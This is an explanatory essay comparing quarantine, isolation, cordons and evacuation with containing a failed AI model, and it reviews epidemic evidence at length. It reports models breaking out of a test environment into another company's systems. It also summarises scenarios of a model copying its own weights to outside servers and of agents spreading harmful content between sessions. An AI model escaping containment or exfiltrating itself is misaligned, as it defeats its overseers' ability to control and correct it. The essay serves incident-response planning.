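# Quarantine and evacuation as a model for isolating an AI system after an incident

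## What are quarantine and evacuation, and what would they be for an AI model?

Quarantine and evacuation limit how many people a hazard reaches while others work to remove it. Quarantine restricts the movement of people who may be carrying a disease, so that they don't pass it on. Evacuation takes people out of a dangerous place.

AI developers and lawmakers now propose similar steps for AI models that fail. They would stop the running copies, lock away the underlying file, and move users to something else. In July 2026, models that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing broke out of their isolated test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. How well "quarantine" and "evacuation" fit such a case depends on what is on each side of the barrier, and describing that precisely requires some terms from both fields.

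### The public-health measures

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) distinguishes isolation from quarantine, though everyday speech treats them as the same thing. In CDC's *About Quarantine and Isolation*, isolation separates people who are sick with a contagious disease from people who are not. Quarantine separates people who may be healthy but have had contact with the disease, and restricts their movement to see whether they become sick.

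*Controlling the Spread of Contagious Disease in an Operational Environment* (Burr, Cubeta and colleagues, 2020), a study for the US military, describes quarantine as a way to prevent spread by infected people, who may become contagious before anyone has noticed and isolated them. Quarantine ends when a quarantined person either falls ill and goes into isolation or has stayed well for long enough, which depends on the incubation period (the time from infection to first symptoms).

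Burr and colleagues also consider quarantine in place, where exposed soldiers stay with their unit while medical staff watch them. They generally prefer it because it disrupts operations least. They make exceptions for diseases such as influenza, which leaves very little time to isolate a patient, and plague, where late treatment has severe consequences.

The word "quarantine" comes from the Italian *quaranta* (forty), because port cities made ships lie at anchor for forty days before landing. The period had grown from the thirty days Ragusa (now Dubrovnik) set in 1377, according to *Etymologia* (2013). Nobody knows for certain why the cities chose forty. *Lessons from the History of Quarantine, from Plague to Influenza A* (Tognotti, 2013) points out that forty days happened to exceed the incubation period of plague and left time for infected fleas to die. Quarantine was almost irrelevant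 against yellow fever and cholera.

Ports quarantined goods as well as people. They unloaded suspect merchandise into separate buildings, aired the wool and cloth, and left wax and sponge in running water for 48 hours. Under the *International Health Regulations (2005)*, the World Health Organization's rules on disease that crosses borders, isolation and quarantine can still apply to baggage, containers, vehicles and goods. An object counts as "suspect" if a state considers that it has had, or may have had, contact with a health risk and could spread disease. This precedent makes it less strange to quarantine an AI model, which is a file of numbers and so closer to cargo than to a passenger.

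A cordon is a line around a place that stops everyone who tries to cross it, whether or not they have been exposed to the disease. During the plague, armed guards held such lines on roads and at city gates. In the cholera epidemic of 1835–1836, Sardinia was the only Italian region to escape, which Tognotti credits to armed men who kept ships from landing anyone or anything on the coast. Unlike quarantine, a cordon aims to protect a group that is still healthy, or at least to delay the disease's arrival, and it can succeed even while the outbreak grows outside.

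Health workers use contact tracing to identify people to quarantine. They ask an infected person to name their contacts, find those people, and repeat the process with any contact who falls ill.

Evacuation reverses the arrangement by moving people away from the hazard. When a dam is failing, for example, residents leave the town below it. Nobody needs to know which of them the water would have reached, but the residents do need somewhere to go.

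### What an AI model consists of

Training a present-day AI model means running a program on huge numbers of examples and repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs improve. Anyone who has the file of weights, the software to load it and suitable computers can run the model. Developers save versions of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. They keep them because an early checkpoint may lack a fault that a later one has.

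An instance is one running copy of a model. A popular model runs as many instances at once, all with identical weights. An agent is an instance with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and a task that it pursues over many steps.

People can also make new models, called derivative models, from an existing one. They can train it further on new data (fine-tuning), merge its weights with another model's, compress its weights to fit a smaller machine, or use distillation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, defines distillation as training in which a "student" model learns by imitating the outputs of a more powerful "teacher". Distillation makes a model's contacts harder to trace, because the student's maker may never have held a copy of the teacher's weights.

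A developer's control over a model's weights depends largely on where they are stored. If the developer runs the model on its own machines, users send requests and get answers without ever receiving the weights. The developer can therefore end access for some or all users, which is called withdrawal. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run them on machines the developer does not own. Closing the developer's own service does not stop these copies, or stolen ones. In a middle case, a cloud company runs the weights under contract, and the developer depends on that company to act.

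### The comparison

For an AI model, isolation means cutting off a copy that has demonstrably failed. Quarantine means restricting suspect copies or relatives, for example an earlier checkpoint that shares most of its training with the failed copy. A cordon would be a boundary around a whole network that stops traffic from every model inside it, faulty or not. Contact tracing means finding every copy, every descendant and every system the model interacted with. Evacuation means moving users and services off the model and onto a fallback, which can be another model, an older version or a human process.

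| | Disease | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A virus, bacterium or other pathogen | Harmful behaviour, and the fault or content that produces it |
| Carrier | An infected person or animal, or a contaminated object | A copy of the weights, or an instance running them |
| Exposed party | People who have had contact with a carrier | Users, connected computer systems, other AI agents |
| Barrier | Distance, a closed ward, a cordon | Blocked access, cut network connections, locked storage |
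| End of isolation | The patient is no longer contagious | Someone repairs or replaces the weights, or clears the content |

Some rows fit better than others. In an epidemic, an exposed person may become a carrier, which is what makes the outbreak grow. A patient who gets a wrong diagnosis from a faulty model does not then give wrong diagnoses to others. Exposure to a model can create a new carrier only if the exposed party is an AI system or someone trains a new model on the outputs.

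The comparison in the last row is also weaker than it looks. Many infections end without treatment, but a model's weights do not change in storage, so a fault would still be there after forty days. The time helps only if people use it to test the model.

### Three situations behind one word

Someone could give the order "quarantine the model" in at least three situations that call for different actions. The following division sorts incidents by where the hazard is, and is not based on any published scheme.

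Sometimes the fault is in every copy from the start. *Healthcare AI as Critical Digital Health Infrastructure* (Lipskiy and Flowerday, 2026) discusses the Epic Sepsis Model, which a vendor distributed inside its hospital record software to warn of sepsis. It is a simple statistical model, unlike a chatbot, but the structure of the problem is the same. Outside researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine. It caught 33% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of the stays it flagged involved sepsis. On a common accuracy scale, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.63, while the vendor had reported roughly 0.76 to 0.83.

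Hospitals that installed the program all got the same weaknesses. If many of them had reported trouble in the same month, it might have looked like an outbreak, but nothing would have spread between them, so isolating them from each other would not have helped. The problem is more like a contaminated batch of medicine than an epidemic, and the remedy is a recall, which for a model means withdrawal. Quarantine in the strict sense has a smaller use here, which is to isolate related models while the developer finds out whether they share the fault.

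Copies of a model can all have the same fault without all showing it. *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* (2026), which follows AI agents much as epidemiologists follow groups of people, reports that agents running the same model often produced different outcomes on identical tasks.

 So one well-behaved instance is poor evidence that the weights are sound.

In other incidents the hazard is content that passes between running systems. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) models this as an epidemic among sessions, where a session is one running conversation or task. A session can turn rogue on its own or after receiving a harmful fragment from another session. It then passes such material on until it recovers or somebody contains it. The harmful material is in the conversation context, which is the text the model is currently working from, and the model's weights don't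 change. One instance of a model can therefore be "infected" while another is healthy. Ending the infected session may be enough to contain the hazard if that session has left nothing behind in shared files or messages.

This situation most resembles contagion, and quarantine in its medical sense fits it best, because an agent that has read a suspect message has been exposed, but nobody yet knows whether it will act on the message. The evidence is thin so far. The measurements in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* cover one session and one handoff between sessions. Researchers still need experiments on whole clusters of agents to measure contact rates, recovery rates and the reproduction number (the average number of agents that each infected agent infects).

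A copy of the model may also be outside the developer's control. The scenarios in *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) include three ways this can happen. A foreign state steals the weights, probably with an insider's help. A company publishes the weights, and within months people find a cheap way round the safeguards. Or a model under development breaks through its containment software and copies itself to a remote data centre. Quarantine requires an authority that can reach the carrier, and the developer cannot reach these copies. Wasil and colleagues conclude that weights, once out, cannot be "unreleased", so they put most of the effort into prevention.

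In a single incident, an agent running on faulty weights might send harmful instructions to other agents and also copy its own weights to an outside server. Withdrawing the model would not affect the other agents' sessions or the outside copy.

### Earlier borrowings from public health

Most writers who have drawn on public health to address AI incidents have borrowed its institutions and statistics. Wasil and colleagues draw on pandemic preparedness, counter-terrorism and cybersecurity to ask how the US government would detect an AI emergency, pass the warning upwards and respond. They propose regular drills and a standing AI office that could be modelled on the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy. Their plan for the first 48 hours of a loss-of-control emergency is to halt development of the dangerous system, secure its weights and convene experts. This is in effect isolation,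 but they do not develop the parallel with disease.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies disease surveillance, rather than quarantine, to AI. It sorts types of AI incident into six phases, from no evidenced occurrence through rapid expansion to rare and mitigated, and corrects the counts for late reporting, growing use and media attention. For the 75 self-driving-car incidents it analysed, reports lagged by 170 days on average. Such late data can inform regulation, but they arrive too late to help decide which copy of a model to isolate immediately.

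*Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* also proposes only observation, with deployed agents monitored the way health authorities monitor drugs after approval. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists contact tracing and quarantines, but as defences against biological attacks that AI might make easier, so the quarantines are for people. Its entry for cyberattacks is closer to quarantine for an AI model. It lists shutting down or separating infected computers while backup systems keep critical operations going, which combines isolation with a form of evacuation, though for ordinary computer systems.

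None of these works fully develops the quarantine comparison. They leave open which models would count as exposed, how long a restriction should last and what finding would end it.

Lipskiy and Flowerday come closest to describing quarantine for an AI model, but they reject the idea. They apply the terms of epidemiology to medical AI. The "agent" is the harmful mechanism, such as a biased model, the "host" is the patient population and the clinics that use it, and "transmission" happens through shared vendors, copied settings and common software. But they argue that containment works through rollback to an earlier version, suppressed interfaces, changed alert thresholds or a safe mode, "and not quarantine", because AI failures do not replicate through person-to-person contact and because hospitals choose to install these systems.

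Part of this disagreement is about words. Rolling a model back or hiding its output from clinicians cuts a faulty model off from the people it could harm, which is isolation as defined above. In a rollback, the older version is the fallback. Their point about replication is more substantial. It is right for the hospital programs they studied, where the fault was in the product that every site received, but that doesn't show it is right for agents that read and act on one another's messages.

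## Under what conditions does quarantine stop an outbreak?

An outbreak shrinks when each infected person passes the disease to fewer than one other person on average. Quarantine can achieve this even if it doesn't prevent every transmission. How many it can miss depends on how readily the disease spreads and how much of the spreading happens before anyone can tell who is infected.

### How much transmission must measures prevent?

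The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people one infected person infects. R starts at its value for a population with no immunity and no precautions, and later measures lower it.

Suppose R is 2.5. Then 100 infected people infect 250 others, who infect 625. If measures prevent a share q of this transmission, each person infects R(1 − q) others instead, and the outbreak shrinks when

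R(1 − q) < 1, which is the same as q > 1 − 1/R.

For R = 2.5, measures have to prevent more than 60% of transmission (1 − 1/R). If they prevent 70%, 100 cases lead to 75, then 56, then 42, and the outbreak ends after about 300 further infections. If they prevent only 50%, 100 cases lead to 125, then 156, and the tenth generation has more than 900.

Quarantine can stop an outbreak without preventing every infection. If each case would otherwise infect 2.5 people on average (R = 2.5), almost 40% of those infections can still happen. A higher R leaves less room for failure, with measures having to prevent 80% of transmission at R = 5 and 90% at R = 10. Other measures can reduce how much quarantine has to prevent. If smaller gatherings and hand-washing have already lowered R from 2.5 to 1.5, quarantine only has to prevent a third of the remaining transmission.

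R is an average, and for many diseases a small minority of infected people cause most of the infections. In *Comparing nonpharmaceutical interventions for containing emerging epidemics*, Peak, Childs and colleagues (2017) simulated chains of infection that began with a single case at R = 0.75. With moderate variation between people, the chains lasted 1.43 generations on average. When a few people caused most of the infections, the average was only 0.26 generations, because most infected people infected nobody. Thompson, Bansal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Infectious disease outbreak controllability* that small outbreaks can also die out by chance without any measures. The end of an outbreak during a quarantine is therefore weak evidence that the quarantine ended it.

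### Isolating only people who have symptoms

The easiest people to isolate are those who are visibly ill. *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable* (Fraser, Riley and colleagues, 2004) shows when isolating them is enough to stop an outbreak. Health authorities had contained the 2003 SARS epidemic without a vaccine, after it had killed at least 800 people, and the researchers wanted to know whether the same methods would work against other diseases.

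Whether isolating patients stops an outbreak depends on R and on θ (theta), the share of transmission that comes from people who don't yet have symptoms or never develop them. If health workers isolate every patient perfectly at the first symptom, they prevent all transmission except the share θ, so each infected person still infects θR others. The outbreak shrinks if θR is below 1, which means θ must be below 1/R. This is the same leak threshold as before, where θ is the leak.

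If a disease has R = 3, isolating people as soon as they show symptoms stops the outbreak only if less than 1/R, or 33%, of transmission happens before symptoms. If the share is 10%, each person infects 0.3 others before isolation and the outbreak dies out. If it is 45%, each person infects 1.35 others, and the outbreak grows by about a third per generation even though nobody with symptoms infects anyone.

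Real isolation is imperfect. If it prevents a fraction ε of the transmission that follows symptoms, the reproduction number becomes R(1 − ε + εθ), which must be below 1 for the outbreak to die out. With R = 3 and θ = 10%, isolation that is 90% effective lowers the number to 0.57, well below 1, but isolation that is 75% effective lowers it only to 0.975.

Fraser and colleagues estimated R and θ for four infections from published studies. The last two columns below follow from their estimates by arithmetic.

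| Infection | R | θ | 1/R | Is perfect isolation of the sick enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | 2–4 | Below 11% | 25–50% | Yes |
| Smallpox | 4–10 | 0–20% | 10–25% | Depends where in these ranges the true values lie |
| Pandemic influenza | Below 21 | 30–50% | Above 5% | Only if R is below roughly 2 to 3.3 |
| HIV | Above 1, up to about 5 | Above 80% | 20–100% | Only if R is below about 1.25 |

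SARS was the easiest of the four to control. Patients were most infectious several days after they fell ill, which left time to get them into hospital. HIV spreads less readily than smallpox but is much harder to stop because people carry it for years without symptoms.

The influenza row is less informative than it looks because the upper limit of 21 comes from an outbreak in a boys' boarding school, where pupils live very close together, and Peak and colleagues used an R of only about 1.5 for ordinary influenza A. Isolating the sick would work in theory at that value, but Fraser and colleagues note that someone who feels ill at work may not go home until the end of the day, which is a long delay for a disease that spreads so fast.

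COVID-19 was close to the limit of what isolating people with symptoms can control. In *Impact of delays on effectiveness of contact tracing strategies for COVID-19*, Kretzschmar, Rozhnova and colleagues (2020) assumed that each infected person infects 2.5 others on average (R = 2.5) and that about 40% of transmission happens before symptoms. Each person would then infect about one other before symptoms appeared, so even perfect isolation of the sick would at best have kept the number of new cases steady, and missed cases would have made it grow. Thompson and colleagues say transmission without symptoms is a key reason the virus still circulates, while the SARS epidemic of 2002–2004 ended.

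θ also depends on what health workers look for. Smallpox begins with a fever and the rash comes later, so isolating at the fever gives a lower θ than waiting for the rash. A test that detects infection in people who feel well has a similar effect, because it lets health workers isolate people who have no symptoms.

### What quarantine of contacts adds

In the example with R = 3 and θ = 45%, each infected person still infects 1.35 others when the sick are isolated. Quarantining contacts would have to prevent about a quarter of this remaining transmission to bring that number below one.

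Symptom monitoring is a cheaper alternative to quarantine. Health workers check on each contact once or twice a day and isolate only those who fall ill. During the West African Ebola epidemic, US officials put a nurse returning from the region in a quarantine tent in New Jersey, and later allowed symptom monitoring at home in Maine. This episode prompted Peak and colleagues' study because there was so little evidence for choosing between quarantine and symptom monitoring, one of the researchers recalled in an interview with the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health.

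Peak and colleagues simulated both measures for seven diseases. In one scenario, health workers traced 90% of contacts, usually within a day, and isolation prevented 90% of a patient's further transmission. Either measure then controlled Ebola and MERS (a coronavirus disease related to SARS). Only quarantine controlled hepatitis A, whose simulated patients became infectious about five days before they had symptoms. Neither was enough for whooping cough, which has a high R and spreads before symptoms appear.

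Quarantine adds little to symptom monitoring when symptoms and infectiousness begin together, because a daily check catches the patient in time. It adds most for diseases that run their course quickly. For influenza A, quarantine brought R more than 65% lower than symptom monitoring did, while the difference for whooping cough was under 10%.

The extra protection requires confining many contacts who turn out not to be infected. Quarantine also works less well if people avoid it. Peak and colleagues support an earlier suggestion that a "partial or leaky quarantine" may be best if it persuades more contacts to take part. For instance, if only 60% of contacts accept a strict quarantine that stops all transmission, it prevents 60% of the transmission from contacts. If 90% accept a looser quarantine that stops 80% of transmission, it prevents 72%.

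### Why delay matters

Health workers can only quarantine a contact after someone has diagnosed the original case and found the contact. By then, the contact may have infected others. Whether quarantine stops an outbreak therefore depends on how long tracing takes compared with the generation time, which is the time between one person's infection and the infections that person causes.

The generation time also determines how fast an outbreak grows. Fraser and colleagues give the doubling time as roughly ln(2) × T/(R − 1), where T is the generation time. At R = 2.5, cases double in about a day if T is two days, and in about a week if T is fifteen. Peak and colleagues used a closely related measure, the interval between one patient's symptoms and the next patient's, with a median of 2.2 days for influenza A and 15.5 days for smallpox. A three-day delay in tracing is longer than the median interval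 for influenza A, but about a fifth of it for smallpox.

Kretzschmar and colleagues calculated how much delay weakens contact tracing for COVID-19. The table gives the share of onward transmission prevented for each diagnosed case, assuming health workers find 80% of the infected contacts.

| Days from symptoms to positive test | Isolation of the case only | Contacts traced 3 days after the test | Contacts traced on the day of the test |
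|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 62% | 80% |
| 1 | 36% | 47% | 69% |
| 3 | 14% | 21% | 42% |
| 7 | 0.5% | 0.7% | 5% |

Slow testing does more harm than slow tracing, because tracing can't start until the test result arrives. Where physical distancing had already lowered R to 1.2, a testing delay of three days or more kept R from falling below one, even when every contact was traced immediately.

Thompson and colleagues note that containment may become infeasible once cases outnumber the available tests or contact tracers, so an outbreak that a small team could have stopped early may be too large for a much bigger team to stop a month later.

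### Evidence from COVID-19

These results all come from theory and simulation. Governments used quarantine on a huge scale during COVID-19, but the pandemic produced little good evidence of how well it works.

Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical research, assessed 51 studies in *Does quarantine, alone or in combination with other public health measures, control coronavirus (COVID-19)?* (2020). Of these, 32 were on COVID-19, including 28 simulations. In simulations, quarantining people exposed to a case prevented 44% to 96% of cases and 31% to 76% of deaths compared with no measures. Cochrane rated this evidence as low-certainty. The other four COVID-19 studies observed real people but had no comparison group without quarantine.

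The simulations' agreement that quarantine helps is weaker evidence than it seems, because a simulation that assumes people in quarantine infect few others is almost guaranteed to show a benefit. The size of the benefit is more useful to know, but the simulations disagreed about it. Their estimates of how much quarantine lowers R ranged from 37% to 88%. At R = 2.5, a 37% reduction would leave the epidemic growing, while an 88% reduction would end it quickly.

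Later research hasn't settled the matter. Ashcroft, McSwiggan and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions as implemented in the UK during the COVID-19 pandemic*, reviewed 97 British studies, of which 85 were simulations and only two were randomised trials. The best evidence, of moderate certainty, was for test-and-release schemes, which let contacts out of quarantine if they test negative. For contact tracing and for isolating contacts, the evidence was inconclusive or of very low certainty. This weak evidence does not show that the measures failed. Trials are rare because withholding quarantine from a random half of exposed people during an epidemic is hard to arrange and justify.

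An accident in England came close to a trial of delayed contact tracing. In September and October 2020, 15,861 positive tests failed to reach the contact-tracing system on time. Patients still got their results, but tracing took about six days to complete instead of three. *Evaluating the impact on health outcomes of an event that resulted in a delay* (Findlater, Pierotti and colleagues, 2023) compared these cases with 43,742 others from the same days. The delay should have mattered most for the people whom the untraced contacts went on to meet. Outside the household, 7.9% of those people caught the virus in the delayed group, against 5.9% in the comparison group. The researchers found no difference inside households, or in hospital admissions or deaths.

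In the *Non-Technical Summary* of their study, Fetzer and Graeber drew a stronger conclusion from the same accident. They compared areas rather than individuals and estimated that contact tracing had a large effect. The two results may be compatible, because Findlater and colleagues could count only the contacts whom patients reported. They would have missed infections among strangers on a bus, for example, which a comparison of areas includes. But areas can differ in ways that researchers don't measure.

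Findlater and colleagues might also have found so little because tracing in England was already slow. Kretzschmar and colleagues calculated that tracing contacts three days after the test adds at most about 12 percentage points to what isolating the case achieves, so further delay could not lose much more than that. The accident is therefore better evidence about the difference between slow and very slow tracing than about what fast tracing could do.

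Simulations of the British system also suggest a modest effect. In *Contact tracing is an imperfect tool for controlling COVID-19 transmission*, well-run tracing lowered R by up to 15%. A 15% reduction reverses an epidemic only if other measures have already brought R below about 1.18.

On 23 January 2020, China banned travel to and from Wuhan, putting a cordon around the whole city. Chinazzi and colleagues (2020), in *Outbreak to pandemic*, simulated the effect using data on flights and on movement within China. They estimated that the ban delayed the epidemic elsewhere in mainland China by only three to five days, but cut the number of cases arriving in other countries from mainland China by 77% in early February. Those arrivals rose again within weeks as infected travellers set out from other Chinese cities.

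The cordon came too late to do more. The team estimated that about 7,500 people elsewhere in mainland China already had the virus the day before the ban. A cordon also reduces only the number of infected people who arrive in a place, not the number each of them infects. Chinazzi and colleagues estimated that cases doubled every 4.2 days. At that rate, blocking nine out of ten infected travellers delays an outbreak at their destination by about two weeks, the time cases take to grow tenfold.

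This delay is valuable if people use it to reduce transmission. In the simulation, cutting travel to and from mainland China by 90% postponed the country's epidemic by no more than two weeks. When transmission also fell by a quarter, the peak moved from around the end of April to late June.

*An investigation of transmission control measures during the first 50 days* (2020), which used case reports and movement data, gives a similar figure for the Wuhan ban, a delay of 2.91 days in the virus reaching other cities. The association could have other causes, since China launched a national emergency response at the same time, but the agreement with the simulation makes a delay of a few days fairly credible.

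### What quarantine assumes

The threshold and the measures based on it depend on facts about infectious disease so familiar that public-health writers rarely state them. Anyone applying the same reasoning to an AI model has to check whether those facts still hold.

- A carrier is in one place at a time. Once a patient is behind a closed door, everything that patient could transmit is behind it too. The formula for isolation relies on this when it subtracts the patient's remaining infections from the total.
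- The disease spreads through contact that a barrier can interrupt. This is why the ports' quarantines were of so little use against yellow fever, which mosquitoes carry. The barrier also has to separate exposed people from one another, which is difficult on a cruise ship, for example.
- The incubation period has an upper limit, so quarantine can end. Peak and colleagues assumed that health workers follow contacts for as long as 95% of infected people take to show symptoms, which would still miss one in twenty.
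- Carriers recover or die. Each barrier therefore has to last only for a limited time, and once R stays below one the outbreak runs out of carriers. If people remained infectious forever, health workers would have to keep every carrier isolated indefinitely, and a single lapse years later could start the outbreak again.

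## When is it safer to move people out than to keep them in?

Confining exposed people protects everyone outside but can endanger the healthy people inside, who have to live alongside infected ones. Evacuation gets healthy people away from that danger, but it can also carry undetected infections to new places. The safer choice depends on how fast the disease spreads where people are now and how well they can be kept apart at their destination.

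Authorities made opposite choices in two cruise ship outbreaks. In February 2020, Japan confined the passengers of the Diamond Princess on board for 14 days, and 712 of the 3,711 people on the ship caught COVID-19. In May 2026, health authorities took most people off the MV Hondius during a hantavirus outbreak and flew them home to quarantine. That outbreak ended with 13 cases, all in people who had been on the ship.

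### Confinement on the Diamond Princess

A passenger who left the Diamond Princess in Hong Kong on 25 January 2020 tested positive on 1 February. Two days later the ship reached Yokohama with 2,666 passengers and 1,045 crew. Japan began the quarantine on 5 February, after the first ten positive tests on board. Passengers had to stay in their cabins for all but about an hour a day, and people who tested positive went to hospitals on land.

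The crew of the Diamond Princess could not isolate themselves as the passengers did, because they slept in communal quarters, had few single rooms and had to keep the ship running (Medley, Marston and colleagues, 2021, *Use of US Public Health Travel Restrictions during COVID-19 Outbreak*). Tokuda, Sakihama and colleagues (2020), in *COVID-19 outbreak on the Diamond Princess Cruise Ship in February 2020*, interviewed 12 health workers who had served on board. Some crew members who later tested positive had continued to serve meals, and at least five passengers who had close contact with them developed symptoms. Nobody had clearly separated clean areas from contaminated ones. At least five quarantine officers caught the virus, and thirteen people from the ship died.

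Much of the transmission happened before the quarantine began, so the quarantine may have worked better than these failures suggest. *Backcalculating the Incidence of Infection with COVID-19 on the Diamond Princess* (Nishiura, 2020) estimates when people were infected from the dates on which 199 people fell ill, using an average incubation period of five days. Infections peaked between 2 and 4 February. From 5 February, passengers without an infected cabin-mate had almost no new infections, apart from about one a day between 8 and 10 February. Infections among the crew peaked on those three days.

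Nishiura also used the early growth in cases to estimate that, without the quarantine, about 2,140 passengers would have had symptoms instead of 149. This estimate is very uncertain because it is a projection of a whole epidemic from its first days.

*SARS-CoV-2 infections among Australian passengers on the Diamond Princess cruise ship* covers 223 passengers, of whom 56 tested positive. Among those with symptoms, 17% fell ill before the quarantine. About two-thirds fell ill within one incubation period of its start, so they could have caught the virus before or during it. The remaining sixth or so fell ill later and probably caught the virus during the quarantine. Sharing a cabin with an infected person during the quarantine raised a passenger's risk of infection about sixfold.

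Nishiura's method could not count infections without symptoms, and there were many. Emery, Russell and colleagues (2020), in *The contribution of asymptomatic SARS-CoV-2 infections to transmission on the Diamond Princess*, also used test results from people who felt well. They estimated that about 1,300 people caught the virus, nearly three-quarters of them without ever having symptoms, and that tests had missed more than half of these infections by the time people left the ship. In their simulation, transmission fell when the passengers' quarantine began, and again after 10 February as contacts among the crew changed.

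The quarantine therefore probably prevented a lot of transmission between cabins, but much less within cabins and among the crew. It is doubtful that this could have stopped the outbreak. *Can ship travel contain COVID-19 outbreak after re-opening* estimates that R on the Diamond Princess was 5.73 before any measures. At that value, measures have to prevent more than 82.5% of transmission to stop an outbreak. On the ships the paper compares, strict measures prevented between 58% and 82%.

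### What an earlier evacuation might have achieved

Rocklöv, Sjödin and Wilder-Smith (2020), in *COVID-19 outbreak on the Diamond Princess cruise ship*, estimated how many people would have been incubating the virus if everyone had left the ship on 3 February or on 19 February. They simulated 3,700 people who mixed evenly, with an incubation period of five days and an infectious period of ten. The simulation matched the reported cases best when they assumed that quarantine cut contacts by 70% and that taking patients ashore shortened the infectious period to four days. Together these changes lowered R from 14.8 to 1.78.

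In the simulation, 2,920 people caught the virus by 19 February with no measures, compared with 613 under the measures Japan took. The quarantine slowed the outbreak but didn't stop it, because the reproduction number was still above one, at 1.78. An evacuation on 3 February would have taken 76 people who were incubating the virus off the ship, compared with 246 if it had happened on 19 February.

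Rocklöv overstated the benefit of early evacuation when he said in a Umeå University press release that it would have limited infections to around 70 passengers, against more than 600 under quarantine. The underlying estimate of 76 includes only people who were still incubating the virus on the day of the evacuation. It leaves out people who were already infectious and anyone the evacuees would have infected later, though the researchers expected some further transmission on land.

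An evacuation on 3 February would also have required unusual foresight, because the only known case that day was the man who had left the ship in Hong Kong. According to *Chronology of COVID-19 Cases on the Diamond Princess Cruise Ship* (Nakazawa, Ino and Akabayashi, 2020), the government at first assumed that the virus was not spreading on board and intended to let people leave at once if they tested negative or had no symptoms. Officials later doubted that they could test everyone on board.

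The estimate of 246 for the later date may be too high. It assumes that the outbreak was still growing on 19 February, whereas Nishiura found hardly any new infections among passengers by then. Emery and colleagues estimated that on 21 February only about 1% of all infections, roughly 13, were too recent for a test to detect. This isn't quite the same as the number of people incubating the virus, but it is far below 246. If the quarantine had nearly stopped transmission by then, waiting did less harm than Rocklöv and colleagues' comparison suggests.

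Their starting value of R is also at the top of a wide range. *Systematic Review on Outbreaks of SARS-CoV-2 on Cruise, Navy and Cargo Ships* lists estimates for the Diamond Princess from 2.28 to 14.8. The higher the true value, the more infections each day of delay would have added.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) compared isolation, evacuation and both together in *A Network Dynamics Model for the Transmission of COVID-19 in Diamond Princess*. They built a network in which each person had about 40 to 50 contacts, mostly within a smaller community on the ship, rather than mixing evenly with everyone. Measures began once a set number of people had symptoms, and an evacuation lasted seven days. They ran each scenario at least 50 times and discarded runs in which no outbreak developed.

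| Measures | People with symptoms when measures began | Total infected by day 50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1,445 |
| Isolation on board, cutting 90% of contacts | 10 | 1,380 |
| Evacuation of 50 people a day | 10 | 1,109 |
| Evacuation of 380 people a day | 50 | 335 |
| Isolation and evacuation of 380 people a day | More than 5 | 44 |

The speed of evacuation made a large difference. At 380 people a day, 2,660 leave within the week, almost as many as there were passengers, compared with only 350 at 50 a day. Evacuating the crew as well as the passengers avoided about 11% of infections in one comparison, probably because crew members meet more people.

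The combined measures look best partly because they began earlier. The fast evacuation alone started only after 50 people had symptoms, so isolation does not explain the whole fall from 335 infections to 44.

Isolation alone does surprisingly badly in this simulation. In a simpler model, cutting 90% of contacts would lower R by about 90%, which should end most outbreaks. Zhu and colleagues attribute the poor result to the virus having already spread unnoticed and the crew still having to serve passengers. They conclude that the real isolation on the Diamond Princess achieved almost nothing, but this is hard to reconcile with the sharp fall in infections that both Nishiura and Emery's team found when it began.

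The evacuation result also depends on the generous assumption that evacuees leave the network and can't infect anyone else. The simulation therefore estimates how evacuation would affect the ship if quarantine at the destination were perfect.

### The evacuation of the MV Hondius

The MV Hondius was a much smaller ship, and its outbreak involved a different virus, the Andes hantavirus. People usually catch hantaviruses from rodents, and Andes virus is the only one known to spread between people. It has no specific treatment or vaccine, and it can kill up to half of those who develop the severe lung disease it causes. Symptoms can take up to 42 days to appear.

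The following timeline comes mainly from van den Berg, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *Andes virus outbreak linked to expedition cruise ship travel*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 April | The ship leaves Ushuaia, Argentina |
| 3–11 April | The first patient falls ill and dies on board; nobody tests for hantavirus |
| 22–24 April | The ship stops at Saint Helena, where 32 passengers leave, a count that includes the dead man |
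| 2 May | The UK and the Netherlands report a cluster of severe illness to the World Health Organization (WHO), and a test detects hantavirus |
| 6 May | Two sick crew members leave Cape Verde on medical flights to the Netherlands |
| 10–11 May | 120 of the 147 people on board leave the ship at Tenerife |
| 18 May | The ship reaches Rotterdam with the remaining 25 crew and two medical staff |
| 2 July | The last contact completes quarantine, and WHO reports that the outbreak is contained |

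The people who left the ship at Saint Helena dispersed before anyone knew about the virus. One was the first patient's partner, who already had symptoms. She flew to Johannesburg on 25 April and boarded a flight to Amsterdam, but got off before take-off because she was so ill, and died the next day. Another passenger fell ill after returning to Switzerland. According to WHO's *How a little-known virus on a cruise ship* (2026), doctors identified that case after WHO warned the 12 countries whose citizens had disembarked there.

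The departure from Tenerife was much more controlled. Medical staff had boarded at Cape Verde, assessed everyone and confined the passengers to their cabins. The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC) then classed everyone on board as a high-risk contact, except the health experts who had joined in protective equipment, so nobody had to reconstruct who had met whom over five weeks at sea. Global Issues' *WHO says hantavirus ship operation completed, monitoring to continue* (2026) reports that eight countries sent nine charter flights and that nobody travelled on a commercial flight.

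Nobody on board had reported symptoms when the ship arrived, yet five people who left at Tenerife turned out to have the virus. WHO (2026) reported on 13 May that a French passenger had become ill during the journey home. Van den Berg and colleagues instead date that passenger's first symptoms to 8 May, two days before the ship arrived. If they are right, the check before departure missed someone who was already ill.

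One Spanish and one Canadian passenger developed symptoms soon after returning. Weekly tests found the last two infections, in a Dutch crew member and another Spanish passenger, about a week before either felt ill. WHO had advised that the evidence did not support routine testing of contacts. But a laboratory later grew infectious virus from a blood sample taken five days before a patient's symptoms began, which suggests waiting for symptoms could have been risky.

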